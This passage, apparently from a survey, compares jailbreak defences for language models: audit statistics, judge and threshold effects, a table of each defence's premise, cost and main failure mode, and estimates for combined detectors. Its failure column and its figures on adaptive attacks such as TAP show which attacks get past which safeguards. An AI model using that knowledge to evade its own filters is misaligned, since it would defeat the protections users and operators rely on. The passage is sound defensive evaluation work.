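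The auditors found that the attack success rate was higher with the defence than without it in 11 of the 30 pairs of model and defence. Five of these pairs involve Erase-and-Check or the perplexity filter, which should only be able to lower the rate. If the rate can rise by 11 points for reasons unrelated to the defence, a 14-point rise under SmoothLLM is weak evidence of harm. The auditors also did not correct for making 30 comparisons, one or two of which would be expected to look significant by chance.

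SmoothLLM may still have weakened Phi-4's refusals. Attacks on Phi-4 succeeded more often with each of the three defences that alter the prompt than with no defence, and less often with the two that only block. Jain and colleagues also found that unusual tokenisation made models slightly more likely to comply with harmful requests. But two of the three prompt-altering defences lowered the attack success rate on Granite. The audit includes only one run of the undefended models, and several runs would show how much the rates vary without any defence.

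### Why the rankings disagree

The mix of attacks alone can change how the defences rank. In Hu and colleagues' results for Llama 2, SmoothLLM leads the perplexity filter by 76.3% to 73.2% when Base64 attacks are included, but the perplexity filter leads by 87.0% to 80.7% when they are left out. There is no correct mix, because nobody knows which attacks a service will face.

Detection rates also depend heavily on the threshold. When Hu and colleagues lowered the permitted false refusal rate for Gradient Cuff on Vicuna from 5% to 3.4%, its detection rate for AutoDAN fell from 49.2% to 24.0%. Their perplexity filter, set to refuse about 5% of harmless prompts, caught every GCG attack. Wang and colleagues set the threshold for their perplexity filter at the highest perplexity of any plain request in JailbreakBench, and it caught 38% of GCG attacks. The two studies used different GCG prompts,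 but the thresholds probably explain much of the gap.

The choice of judge changes the results more for some defences than for others. On Vicuna, SmoothLLM's attack success rate was 58.7% when judged by keyword search and 23.5% when judged by GPT-4, since garbled prompts often get harmless answers. Switching to GPT-4 cut Gradient Cuff's lead from 33 percentage points to about 11, and on Llama 2 the lead disappeared. Base64 attacks also look more dangerous under a keyword search. With the perplexity filter on Llama 2, the keyword search counted 96% of the Base64 prompts as successes. GPT-4 counted 4.6% of the prompts across all six attacks, so at most 28% of the Base64 prompts can have worked.

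Attack success rates without a defence depend on the model, as the gap between Vicuna and Llama 2 shows. GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP also tailor their prompts to the model they attack, so even a separate filter such as Llama Guard gets different scores when it protects different models.

Trained detectors have an advantage on attacks that resemble their training data, as SafeQuant did on WordGame. Prompt Guard may be another example. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, it blocked all of the hand-written jailbreaks and all prompts from LLM-Fuzzer, which modifies hand-written templates. But it let through 94% of the prompts from TAP and DrAttack, and almost everything from the multilingual and multi-turn attacks.

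### The defences side by side

The table summarises the assumptions behind each defence and where it tends to fail. The compute figures are for a model with seven billion weights, a 300-token prompt and a 200-token answer, and "one answer" means the computation for an ordinary reply.

| Defence | Premise | Access needed | Cost of the check | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Attacks are improbable text | Token probabilities from any model | Up to 0.6 answers | Fluent attacks |
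| SmoothLLM | Small edits break attacks | Repeated queries | About 10 answers | Semantic jailbreaks, and garbled questions from honest users |
| Semantic Smoothing | Rewording breaks attacks | Repeated queries | Several rewrites and answers | Attacks whose meaning survives rewording |
| Erase-and-Check | Deleting a short stretch exposes the request | A safety filter | 21 to many thousands of filter checks | Reworded requests, and false refusals |
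| GradSafe | Harmful prompts have similar weight gradients | Model weights | 1.8 answers | Requests hidden in another task |
| SafeQuant | Large gradients fall in telltale positions | Model weights and labelled prompts | One forward pass, a partial backward pass and clustering | Unknown for new attack templates |
| Gradient Cuff | Small nudges change how often the model refuses attacks | Embedding layer | Up to 110 answers | Fluent attacks on weakly aligned models |
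| Token Highlighter | A few tokens cause the model to comply | Model weights and embeddings | One forward and one backward pass | Attacks spread over the whole prompt |
| Llama Guard | Harmful prompts resemble its training examples | The text alone | About 0.7 answers | Encoded requests |

### Combining defences

An operator can run two detectors and block a prompt if either one flags it. The pair then stops at least as many attacks as the better of the two, and refuses at most as many harmless prompts as the two rates added together. Hu and colleagues did not test such pairs, but their figures allow an estimate, apart from random variation in the models' answers:

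| Model and defences | Attacks stopped | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, Llama Guard alone | 77.3% | 4.0% |
| Vicuna, with perplexity filter | at least 81.8% | 5.8% to 9.8% |
| Vicuna, with Gradient Cuff | at least 88.5% | 4.0% to 7.4% |
| Llama 2, Llama Guard alone | 76.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2, with perplexity filter | at least 78.3% | 5.2% to 9.2% |
| Llama 2, with Gradient Cuff | at least 91.0% | 4.0% to 6.2% |

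A perplexity filter adds very little overhead to Llama Guard and stops the GCG attacks that Llama Guard misses. It doesn't help against Base64 attacks on Llama 2, where the filter and Llama Guard each stop only 4%. Gradient Cuff stops those attacks but adds far more overhead.

Combining two defences helps most when they fail on different attacks. A perplexity filter and SmoothLLM both use less compute than Gradient Cuff, but on Vicuna the two together would stop no more than about 1.4% of AutoDAN prompts. A third detector that also misses most AutoDAN prompts would mainly add false refusals.

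A combination can also do worse than one of its parts. Hu and colleagues added Self-Reminder's instructions to the prompt of a model protected by Gradient Cuff. On Vicuna, the pair stopped 63.7% of attacks, compared with 47.2% for Self-Reminder alone and 66.5% for Gradient Cuff alone. On Llama 2, the pair stopped 92.0% and refused 12.6% of harmless prompts, while Gradient Cuff alone stopped 96.8% and refused 7.0%. The two defences interfere with each other because the instructions change the responses that Gradient Cuff uses to make its decision. Separate filters that read only the prompt don't have this problem.

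With a second detector, an attacker who knows about the defences needs prompts that get past both. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, TAP succeeded 97.6% of the time with no filter, 28.4% with OpenAI's moderation filter, and 88.3% when the attacker accounted for the filter. None of these studies ran the same test with two filters at once.
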